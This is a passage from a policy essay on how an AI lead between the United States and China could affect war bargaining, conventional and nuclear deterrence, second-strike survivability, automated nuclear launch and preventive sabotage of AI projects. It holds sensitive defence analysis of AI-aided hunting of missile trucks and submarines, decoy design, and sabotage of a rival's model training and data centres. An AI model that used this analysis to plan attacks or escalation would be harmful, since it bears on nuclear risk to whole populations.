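But an AI lead gives one side better information. Suppose that secret software raises the stronger state's true chance of winning to 80 per cent, while its rival still believes that the odds are even. The stronger state now expects $60 from war and the weaker one $30, so the room for a deal shrinks from $40 to $10. If the true figure is 90 per cent, no room is left. If the rival had known about the 80 per cent, it would have expected nothing from war, and the room for a deal would still be $40, though the terms would favour the stronger state. In this model, a lead makes agreement harder when the rival doesn't know about it.

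Fearon points out that sensible leaders know their rivals have secrets, and so ought to doubt their own estimates. Sharing the secrets would help, but states often don't because it could leave them vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. They refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because they did not think Japan would dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. That condition suggests why Tokyo could not have corrected the Russian view by explaining its plans.

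Counting an enemy's ships also has limits. Fearon shows that two states can agree completely about who would win and still go to war, if one doesn't know what losses the other would accept. Satellite images of every Chinese landing craft won't reveal how many casualties Beijing would tolerate. Pruet and colleagues think AI might eventually help with this too, by inferring roughly what leaders said in private. A government would have to trust that inference a great deal before risking a war on it.

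### When better spying invites an attack

Philip Arena and Scott Wolford, in *Arms, Intelligence, and War*, write that spying on a rival's arms can also prompt an attack. The attacker's break-even calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose an attacker cannot tell whether the defender is weak, which would give an attack a 0.6 chance of success, or strong, which would give it a 0.1 chance. If both are equally likely, the average chance is 0.35, which is below the break-even point of 0.375, so the attacker does not attack. If spying then reveals that the defender is weak, the chance rises to 0.6 and an attack becomes worthwhile.

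If the attacker has AI that can tell whether the defender is strong or weak, it still won't attack a strong defender, but it will attack a weak one because its chance of success is then 0.6. Uncertainty about the defender's strength had previously deterred the attacker. Removing that uncertainty raises the chance of war from zero to 50 per cent, even though nobody has bought new weapons.

The effect of better intelligence depends on which government has it and what that government wants. If China were considering an invasion of Taiwan, better American intelligence could help deter it, while better Chinese intelligence about gaps in Taiwan's defences could encourage it. Beijing sees the roles reversed, since Chinese planners also worry about what a well-informed United States might do.

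### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

The best-known recent test of early warning counts against the deterrence argument, because Russia invaded Ukraine even though the United States had revealed that it knew of the plans. In November 2021 CIA Director William Burns travelled to Moscow to tell Russian officials that the United States knew what they were preparing. In December American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. On 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion, President Joe Biden said publicly that he was convinced Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and that Kyiv would be a target.

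The warnings were right about the attack and its main target, and Putin had heard them. Washington had even published secret intelligence, at some risk to its sources. Putin attacked anyway, which shows that knowing about an attack in advance is not enough to stop it.

The formula helps explain why Russia invaded despite the warnings. They took away most of its surprise, but Russian planners seem to have expected Kyiv to fall within days anyway. An attacker who puts the chance of success without surprise at 0.8 has little reason to care about losing it. Biden had also ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. The main threat was severe sanctions, a form of deterrence by punishment, and Putin evidently thought Russia could bear them.

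Moscow badly overestimated how easily it would win. American intelligence could not fix that, because a lead in intelligence improves the defender's knowledge, and the mistake was in Russia's estimate of its own chances. Deterrence by denial depends on the attacker's estimate. A leader whose generals are afraid to bring bad news may never hear how good the defender's software is.

The Ukraine case has limits as evidence about China and the United States. The warning there came without a promise to fight, and in a crisis over Taiwan Washington might promise more, or at least say less about what it won't do. Ukraine is also only one failure of deterrence, and successes are much harder to spot because a government that considers an invasion and drops the idea has little reason to say so. The case is therefore strong evidence against the idea that warning deters by itself, but only weak evidence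 that warning fails to deter when the defender can use it to defeat the attack.

### Are automated threats more believable?

Most of the evidence on response is about threats of punishment. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports three experiments on whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a computer will carry it out. The reasoning comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Similarly, a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine can no longer back down after considering the consequences.

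In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin wants to stop NATO from using missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. All participants first read a vague warning that did not mention using nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO attacked them that way. In one version Putin would make the final decision, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

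The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 British citizens. Making the threat explicit had a large effect whether or not the launch was automated. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing Putin's line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. People who read the explicit threat with an automated launch put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the explicit threat without automation.

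The second experiment, on about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, was a harder test. Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to cross the line.

In October 2024 they put the toned-down version to 117 members of the British Parliament (MPs), each of whom read all three kinds of threat. The table gives the effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat that a human would carry out:

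| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | up 12.3 points | up 0.6 points (not significant) |
| Estimated chance of a nuclear launch by mistake | up over 13 points | up 1.6 points (not significant) |
| Willingness to cross Putin's line | strong opposition rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent | support fell by about 9 points |

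The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they did not think it was any more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody can bargain with, and so been more cautious. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for backing down from a computer. The MPs' answers are more informative than the public's because MPs are closer to the people who would decide, and they suggest a modest effect at most.

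These experiments support the case for superior AI less than they might seem to. The threat worked because Putin had given up control, and a simple computer with a crude trigger could take over that control as well as an advanced one. The Soviet Union had a partly automated system, Dead Hand, during the Cold War. The threat also came from an aggressor trying to keep what it had taken, so automation could help an attacker as easily as a defender.

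The scenario also did not test whether people would believe the threat, because every participant was told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and that the automated system was switched on. In a real crisis, the other side would have to judge this from evidence that the threatening state had strong reasons to fake. Explicit threats also had drawbacks. In the first experiment, they made the public more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automating nuclear launches, which they consider extremely dangerous.

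### Signs that a rival has noticed

A claim that AI is deterring China should come with evidence from the Chinese side, such as a change in what the PLA writes, buys or practises. If the PLA spends more on decoys, for example, or stops gathering ships in a few large ports, it has probably noticed that American surveillance is good. American test results and confidence aren't enough, since Beijing may not know about the tests or share the confidence.

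Those same changes would also help China defeat the surveillance. A rival that is working around an advantage takes it seriously but hasn't given up on attacking. Analysts who treat every Chinese countermeasure as proof that deterrence is working will be most confident just as the advantage is wearing off. Cancelled or repeatedly postponed plans would be better evidence of hesitation, but outsiders rarely see them, and a weak economy or a purge of generals could also explain them.

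China might also switch to a different kind of attack. In Fearon's model, a state chooses how much to take, and trying to take more carries a greater risk of war. If the United States had a lead in finding invasion fleets, China might give up on a landing and instead blockade Taiwan or seize a small outlying island. AI that spots landing craft would do little against a blockade by coastguard ships that are already at sea and have not fired at anyone.

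## Testing whether the advantage threatens nuclear retaliation

An American system that picks out landing craft in satellite images could also look for the trucks that carry China's nuclear missiles. Even if Washington built it only to defend Taiwan, Chinese leaders would have to consider whether it could help destroy their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the United States will keep improving its sensors and precision weapons for conventional wars, and that an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces would depend on the same equipment.

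China keeps long-range nuclear missiles in underground silos, on trucks and on submarines. To disarm it, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of them at nearly the same time and shoot down any that China still launched. Silos don't move, so the hard part is finding the trucks and submarines.

### Finding trucks and submarines

Crews hide missile trucks in tunnels, under bridges and under netting, and can move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. Radar satellites see through darkness and cloud, drones can watch a road for hours, and listening posts can pick up a unit's radio. Each source leaves gaps, which AI could help fill by combining them. Suppose a satellite detects a large vehicle leaving a garrison at midnight, and an hour later an aircraft intercepts a short radio message 30 kilometres away. A busy analyst might never connect the two, but a program trained on how fast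 the trucks drive and which roads can bear their weight might do so and narrow the search from a province to a few valleys.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy said the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can process. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives developers plenty of pictures for training.

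*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated constellations of radar satellites trying to follow missile trucks. In the simulations, tracking the trucks took at least 50 satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that cheap or existing countermeasures could defeat the system.

Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. An AI search would combine faint sounds, magnetic readings of steel hulls, and satellite radar images of the slight wake a submarine can leave on the surface. Seabed sensors could detect a submarine passing through a narrow strait, and underwater drones could then try to follow it. Chinese submarines are more exposed than American ones because they have to use such straits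 to reach the open ocean.

Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined AI along with quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. The only real improvement, a gradual one, came from AI that processes the sounds from passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive today. In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), which covers Chinese, Russian and American submarines, Tom Stefanick points out that a state can also use the new sensors to protect its own submarines from whatever is hunting them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

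### From a sighting to a kill

A missile truck can keep moving after a satellite spots it. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacker's missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of the sighting, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes 10 minutes, the area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. Roads would narrow it further. Doubling the truck's speed quadruples either area, which is why Winter-Levy counts faster trucks among the cheap countermeasures.

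An attacker could try to destroy a Chinese missile truck by covering the whole area it might be in with nuclear explosions, but the attacker has a limited number of warheads. Otherwise it has to keep tracking the truck and send new coordinates to a weapon in flight. It would have to do this for every truck at once, deep inside China, while Chinese forces jammed the signals or attacked the satellites. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that most of these difficulties have little to do with AI.

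To destroy an enemy's missile submarines, an attacker needs a weapon close to each one at the right moment. Winter-Levy said a missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one escaped, its retaliation could leave the attacker with nothing it would consider a victory.

Cyberattacks might give the attacker more time by delaying China's order to retaliate. But the attacker cannot test its malware on China's real nuclear networks without risking discovery, and if China discovered the test, it could think the war had started.

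### How many launchers survive

Suppose the defender has n launchers and the attacker has a chance p of destroying each. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, then

average number of survivors = n(1 − p)

chance that none survives = pⁿ

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 10 | about 1 in 38,000 |
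| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 200 | 0.99 | 2 | 13% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would more often than not still face at least one nuclear missile, although that success rate would be excellent by most military standards. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, it would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent per launcher. If the defender doubled its launchers without hiding any of them better, an attacker with a 99 per cent success rate would see its chance of destroying them all fall from 37 to 13 per cent.

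In practice, failures are unlikely to be independent. If the software mistakes a new kind of camouflage net for a farm building, it will miss every truck under such a net. In the extreme case, all the attempts succeed or fail together. The average number of survivors is still one, but the attacker then has a 99 per cent chance of destroying everything and a 1 per cent chance of destroying nothing.

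A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the system works as designed and destroys each launcher with a chance of 0.999. There is a 5 per cent chance that something goes wrong across the whole system, which lowers the figure to 0.819. The average for each launcher is again 0.99, but the chance that none survives is very different:

| How failures occur | 100 launchers | 200 launchers |
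|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37% | 13% |
| Partly together | 86% | 78% |
| All together | 99% | 99% |

Shared failures therefore make a perfect strike more likely, but they also make the bad outcomes far worse for the attacker. In the mixed case, the attacker has a one-in-20 chance of leaving about 18 of the 100 launchers intact. Shared failures also make buying more launchers of the same kind much less useful to the defender, who would do better to add a different kind of weapon, such as submarines, that the same mistake would not expose.

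The attacker can't measure that 5 per cent, because it can test a missile but can't rehearse a surprise attack on every Chinese launcher. A flaw that affects all its missiles might show up only during the real attack. Lalwani asked how a president would react to hearing that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and most presidents would presumably have some doubts.

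How many surviving weapons are enough to deter is partly a matter of judgement. A chapter in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, describes an optimistic school that thinks even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. On that view, the attacker in the first row of the table would be deterred, and so would one with a 37 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, because it would still risk losing a city.

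Missile defence could change the result by intercepting the surviving missiles. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the current American system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If ten missiles with one warhead each survived, the United States could fire four interceptors at each. Each missile would then have about a 4 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one did would be about one in three. This again assumes that failures are independent, and also that the missiles carry no decoys. A submarine with dozens of warheads would use up the interceptors.

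### The case that retaliation is becoming vulnerable

Lieber and Press's work is the usual starting point for the argument that retaliation is becoming less secure. States have protected their nuclear weapons by putting them behind concrete, hiding them, and having many of them. Missiles are now accurate enough to destroy weapons behind concrete, better sensors make hiding harder, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War.

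Their best evidence is that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and, by their estimate, about a 90 per cent chance by 2017, thanks to better guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's own position. If each warhead's result is independent, two warheads now give a 99 per cent chance, which would have taken 49 warheads in 1985. AI had little to do with that improvement, but because of it, an attacker who found the defender's missile trucks and submarines could probably destroy its silos too.

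Their evidence on hidden weapons is thinner. They note that American-led forces had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991 and that sensors are much better now. In a letter to the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (2018), Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald objected that this evidence included only trends that favoured the side doing the searching, and that jamming, anti-satellite weapons and new kinds of launcher would improve too. Carr and MacDonald also argued that the danger to silos mattered little, since only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in them. That argument is weaker now because China has since built large new fields of silos.

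Lieber and Press replied that countermeasures work, but mainly for countries that can afford them. They also pointed out that the United States had successfully tracked Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Winter-Levy attributes that success partly to the submarines' noise and the narrow waters they had to cross. The episode shows that a period of vulnerability can occur and then end. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator, warns that another such period may be coming, because new sensors and the analysis of huge datasets may expose both mobile missiles and submarines.

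Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, made the newest version of the argument in June 2026 in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Pimpale argues that high costs, more than physics, have prevented a disarming strike, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leading country by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork.

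The argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the defender gains the advantage. The leading country could then afford radar satellites to find trucks, lasers in orbit to look for submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles with small warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to use them.

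Pimpale supports the tenfold figure with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration took 21 or 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent mostly went on making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and office work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of making and launching rockets would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

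Pimpale answers that parts are expensive for the same reason. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Much of that price covers design and testing costs, which are spread over a few sales. A country that ordered tens of thousands of star trackers would pay far less for each, with or without AI, and so would a rival that ordered as many.

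Interceptors in space also have problems that cheaper engineering would not solve. The United States already plans to include some in Golden Dome, its missile defence programme. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) calculate that a constellation would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The satellites fall out of orbit and need replacing. The number required depends heavily on how long the target missile's engines burn, so a rival could force the United States to buy more by building faster-burning missiles. Stein and colleagues also say Russia and China could easily deploy highly effective countermeasures.

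The timeline is probably the weakest part of the case. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build all this after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The American lead in models is now about half a year. If that lead held, China would have AI as good as the model that designed the first American satellite long before the last one was in orbit. The argument needs a much larger lead, which Pimpale thinks could develop as AI speeds up its own improvement and governments stop secrets from leaking between laboratories.

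### Hiding with AI

Pimpale expects the attacker to adapt faster because it has better AI. Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence under uncertainty*, argues instead that AI greatly helps the side that is hiding. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's 2025 review of the book, explains the two main steps of the argument.

Sensors break and enemies plant false information, so an analyst with conflicting reports needs a theory about which ones to ignore. That theory can't come from the reports themselves. If it is wrong, more data may only make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer.

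The second comes from computational complexity, the field of computer science that studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose satellite images show 40 trucks, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. That gives about a trillion possible combinations, and ten more trucks would multiply the total by 1,024. More data rules out some combinations but also adds relationships to check, such as which trucks travel together or share a radio network. In the worst cases, the computing needed grows faster than anyone can supply it.

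Lin points out that the complexity argument applies to the worst cases, and that ordinary ones may be much easier. An approximate answer is also often good enough and takes far less computation. The argument is therefore rather weak against software that finds tanks on a battlefield, where missing one in ten is tolerable. It is stronger against a disarming strike, because with an approximate answer some launchers would survive.

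Decoys are the simplest way to exploit this. Imagine 100 real launchers and 400 decoys. The attacker's software recognises 95 of the real launchers but also mistakes a fifth of the decoys for launchers, giving 175 targets. At two warheads each, the attacker needs 350 warheads instead of 200, and five real launchers remain untargeted. If the attacker set the software to accept weaker evidence, and it then identified 99 real launchers but also mistook half the decoys for launchers, the attacker would need almost 600 warheads and would still leave one real launcher untargeted.

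AI can improve the decoys. Another review, Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated fakes with false radio signals and radar deception. A plywood truck might fool a camera, but to fool software that checks several sources at once, it also needs the right heat and radio traffic and a believable driving routine. A generative model could produce much of that.

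The defender also knows its own forces. Chinese engineers can photograph a decoy beside a real launcher, run their own detection software on both, and improve the decoy until the software can't tell them apart. American engineers have to guess what the decoy looks like. This knowledge helps even a country with somewhat worse AI. Lalwani notes that some useful measures, such as covering roads with netting, need no AI.

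States can also respond by building larger arsenals. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to deploy more strategic nuclear weapons. AI may not be the main reason, but a state that worries about it has another argument for expanding its arsenal. Lieber and Press warned in 2017 that further nuclear cuts could be destabilising, because they leave an attacker fewer targets while its sensors and conventional weapons improve.

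Geist's side has the stronger argument for the next several years, at least between the United States and China. Published studies of submarines and missile trucks mostly favour the side hiding them, and the case for the attacker depends on equipment that nobody has built. But much of the relevant evidence is secret, and a government planning its nuclear forces can't assume that its rival hasn't secretly learned to find them.

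### What a frightened rival does

Chinese leaders may therefore react to an American lead that couldn't disarm them. Pimpale expects these reactions to begin before the satellites and interceptors are complete, and that prediction seems more likely to be right than the one about costs.

The simplest reaction is to raise the alert level. Pimpale notes that China and Russia keep their missile trucks in garrisons in peacetime and send them out when tension rises. In a garrison, a truck is as easy to target as a silo. Sending out more trucks and submarines makes a surprise attack much harder, but it also puts more nuclear weapons on public roads and may look to Washington like preparation for war.

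Launch on warning protects silo-based missiles in another way, by firing them before the attack arrives. But the government has to act on sensor data and can't call the missiles back. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China. Pimpale thinks leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and give the order, while missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten. A state that fears such an attack can't rely on launch on warning unless it takes some of the decision away from its leaders.

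One way to ensure that a country can retaliate even if its leaders are killed is to delegate authority in advance. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan allowed military commanders to use nuclear weapons in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Delegation makes it much less useful to kill the leaders, but more people can then start a nuclear war by mistake or on their own initiative.

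As a last resort, a state could automate part of its retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that as AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, states might let AI make launch decisions. The nearest precedent is the Soviet system Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, but sources disagree about how it worked.

In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, someone first had to switch Perimeter on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that in most accounts Perimeter fired rockets that broadcast the launch order to commanders. Winter-Levy describes it more simply as a system that would trigger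 retaliation automatically. Experts dispute whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

The most important disagreement about Perimeter is whether a person still had to choose to launch. If the official in the bunker could refuse, the system mainly delegated launch authority, with the timing set by a machine. If the official only carried out the procedure, or if nobody was there, the launch decision was automated.

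Perimeter may even have made Soviet leaders less hasty. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow in any case can wait to see whether a warning is real. The system also waited for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. An AI system that launched when it detected incoming missiles would lack that safeguard, and it would remove the human doubt that stopped a Soviet false alarm from escalating in 1983.

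Fear of losing a conventional war could push a state the same way, even if its nuclear weapons were well hidden. If AI let American forces win in days, Beijing might worry that the fighting would reach its command posts before it could make a considered nuclear decision. The risk is greater if nuclear and conventional forces share radios and headquarters, since an attack on conventional command would then also disrupt nuclear command.

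### Horowitz's thesis

Horowitz (2026) generalizes from these reactions, predicting that the less confidence a nuclear state has in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. Michael Horowitz, who was a Pentagon official responsible for emerging technology until 2024, reasons that armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control. AI could make nuclear systems less reliable and harder to control, partly because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks to train it on. A state that can retaliate whatever happens has little reason to accept those risks, but a state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first half-hour of an attack might accept them.

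Horowitz expects Russia, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted than the United States to automate parts of their nuclear forces. Russia has publicised Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, though how close it is to deployment is disputed. While the nuclear-capable B-21 bomber was in development, the general in charge of the US Air Force's nuclear forces said he liked having "the man in the loop".

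The danger of this temptation also depends on how well people understand the technology. Horowitz describes a three-stage cycle that begins with automation bias. In one experiment, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it did not point out, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

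After some disappointments, trust can fall below what the technology deserves, even as the technology improves. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better repeating rifles. Leaders with too little trust in AI might ignore software that correctly identified a false alarm in a nuclear crisis, or refuse to install software that would have given them more time to think. Slightly too much distrust may still be useful in a missile-warning centre. With experience, trust comes to match performance more closely, which Horowitz calls calibration. Training can speed up this process, while an early accident can set it back.

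Fear of losing a second strike is most dangerous when combined with too much trust in automation. A state that doubts it could retaliate has a motive to automate, and if it also overrates the software, it will overlook the flaws that are the main reason not to. Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest in the first stage, and military AI is still at an early stage. An American lead could worsen both problems for China by making Chinese nuclear weapons seem less secure and American-style automation seem more effective than it is.

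Russia fits the thesis less well than Horowitz suggests. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, with many missile-carrying trucks and submarines, so its second strike should be fairly secure. Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to weak conventional forces, which is a different cause from a vulnerable arsenal. Horowitz also suggests that autocrats may want to automate because they distrust their own officers. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments on automated threats point to a motive that even a secure state could have, since a threat that nobody can call off may be useful in bargaining.

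### Evidence that would test it

Horowitz calls the thesis an empirical question and accepts that there is little evidence yet. To test it fairly, researchers would first rank nuclear states by how secure each believes its second strike to be, using evidence such as how many submarines it keeps at sea and what its officers write about surviving an attack. Only then would they look at which states automate warning or launch, because if they looked at automation first, they would be tempted to conclude that a state that automates must have been afraid.

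The Soviet Union had good reason to worry about its second strike while it was developing Perimeter. Pimpale reports that a secret American study in 1983 found that the new MX missile might, on generous assumptions, be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Soviet submarines were vulnerable as well. But the Soviet Union was also an autocracy with an ageing leadership, so this one case can't show which of these factors led it to develop Perimeter.

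China could provide a better test over the next decade. Its political system is likely to stay much the same while its nuclear arsenal grows. If Horowitz is right, China's interest in automated launch should fall as it deploys more missiles and quieter submarines, and rise if the United States gets better at tracking Chinese forces faster than China gets better at hiding them. The thesis would look doubtful if China automated more as its forces became safer, or if the United States automated launch while its submarines remained hard to find. It would also look doubtful if a vulnerable state had the technology to automate launch but kept the decision slow and in human hands.

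Much of this will be hard to see. Several nuclear powers have publicly pledged to keep humans in control, but these pledges are weak evidence because outsiders cannot inspect the software. Satellites can show whether missile trucks leave their garrisons more often and whether more submarines are at sea, but those are signs of fear rather than automation. New warning radars and satellites are also ambiguous, because a state needs them both to launch on warning and to recognise a false alarm.

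## Testing whether a lead tempts either side to attack first

A state that falls behind in military AI can hide its weapons better and raise its alert level, but it could also attack before the gap widens. That would be a preventive war, in which a government fights now because it expects to be weaker later. The leading state might attack for a different reason, the belief that its software has made war quick and limited its losses. Because these motives differ, they need separate tests.

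### Why a promise of restraint may not help

A leading power could try to calm its rival by promising not to abuse its lead. Fearon's 1995 article explains why the rival might not believe the promise. Two states that both prefer a deal to war can still fight because of a commitment problem, in which one of them will later have a reason to break the deal and nobody will be able to stop it.

Fearon's two evenly matched states have $100 to divide, and war is worth $30 to each after its $20 cost. Suppose that AI will raise one state's chance of winning to 95 per cent next year. To avoid a war now, the rising state would promise the other $40 and keep $60. Next year, though, war will be worth $95 − $20 = $75 to the rising state, so it will do better by breaking the promise and conceding at most $25. The declining state can foresee this, so it prefers the $30 it expects from fighting today.

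The problem can arise without either state misjudging anything, but only when the shift in power is large compared with the cost of fighting. Here the declining state's expected winnings fall by $45, which is more than the $40 that a war would cost the two states together. If AI raised the rising state's chance only to 80 per cent, the rising state would still be willing to concede up to $40 next year, and the declining state would have no reason to fight. If nuclear weapons raised the cost of war to $60 each, no shift would be large enough, because the combined cost of $120 would exceed the whole $100 prize.

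Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task, could produce an unusually large shift in power. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a state normally loses trade and allies when it breaks a treaty, but a state that nobody else could resist would have little to fear from such penalties. Delaney estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that the sole owner of superintelligence would become that dominant. A reader who had spent time on the same question replied that the chance was under 10 per cent, because weapons good enough to overcome nuclear retaliation would be so hard to build.

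A leading state could try to bind itself in advance. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. Beijing would also have to trust that the rule was in the software.

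### What the attacker expects from waiting

The attacker's formula can include the fear that the status quo will get worse. In the earlier example, an attack with a 0.35 chance of success was worth −4, less than the status quo's value of 0. If the attacker's leaders expect the status quo to fall to −10, the same attack becomes the better choice, even though it will still probably fail. The break-even chance of success drops from 0.375 to about 0.31.

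The −10 is only a forecast, and could mean either a certain loss of 10 or a 10 per cent chance of losing 100. In the second case, nine times out of ten the government would be starting a war to avoid a loss that was never going to happen. Waiting also leaves time to catch up, which matters a lot when the leader's models are only about half a year ahead.

Leaders attack preemptively out of a more immediate fear, that the other side is about to strike. Suppose that attacking has a payoff of −4, while waiting has a payoff of 0 if the rival does nothing and −60 if the rival strikes first. Attacking is better than waiting if leaders put the chance of a strike above one in 15. The rival can do the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025),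 Fearon considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely and sees more danger in this sort of mutual fear during an intense crisis.

All these sums use a loss of 60 for a failed attack. The loss could be far larger against a nuclear power. If it were 1,000, the attack would be worth 35 − 650 = −615, and a government would attack only if it expected waiting to be nearly as bad as a nuclear war.

The history of preventive attacks fits this. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The clearest preventive motive among great powers predates the nuclear age. German generals expected Russian rearmament to make Russia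 too strong to beat by about 1917. In 1912 their chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better".

### Deterring an AI breakthrough with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on the fear of falling behind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project to develop superintelligence, because it would be in danger whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. In their view, each power knows the others would do this, so none dares to race for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War.

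The sabotage could start with hidden interference that spoils a model's training and end with physical attacks on data centres and power plants. Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation, often confused with it, that they should try to keep this balance stable while they develop AI slowly together.

Both claims need four things to be true:

1. A state that is behind expects to lose nearly all its power if the leader gets superintelligence first.
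2. It can see the leader's progress well enough to know when to act.
3. It can do enough damage to matter without starting a major war.
4. The leader limits its retaliation and slows down.

### Would China expect to be disempowered?

The main argument that China wouldn't need to worry is in Fearon's chapter. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to make North Korea give up its own. AI that made the American economy many times larger would not change this, because economic size no longer decides whether a country can protect itself from conquest.

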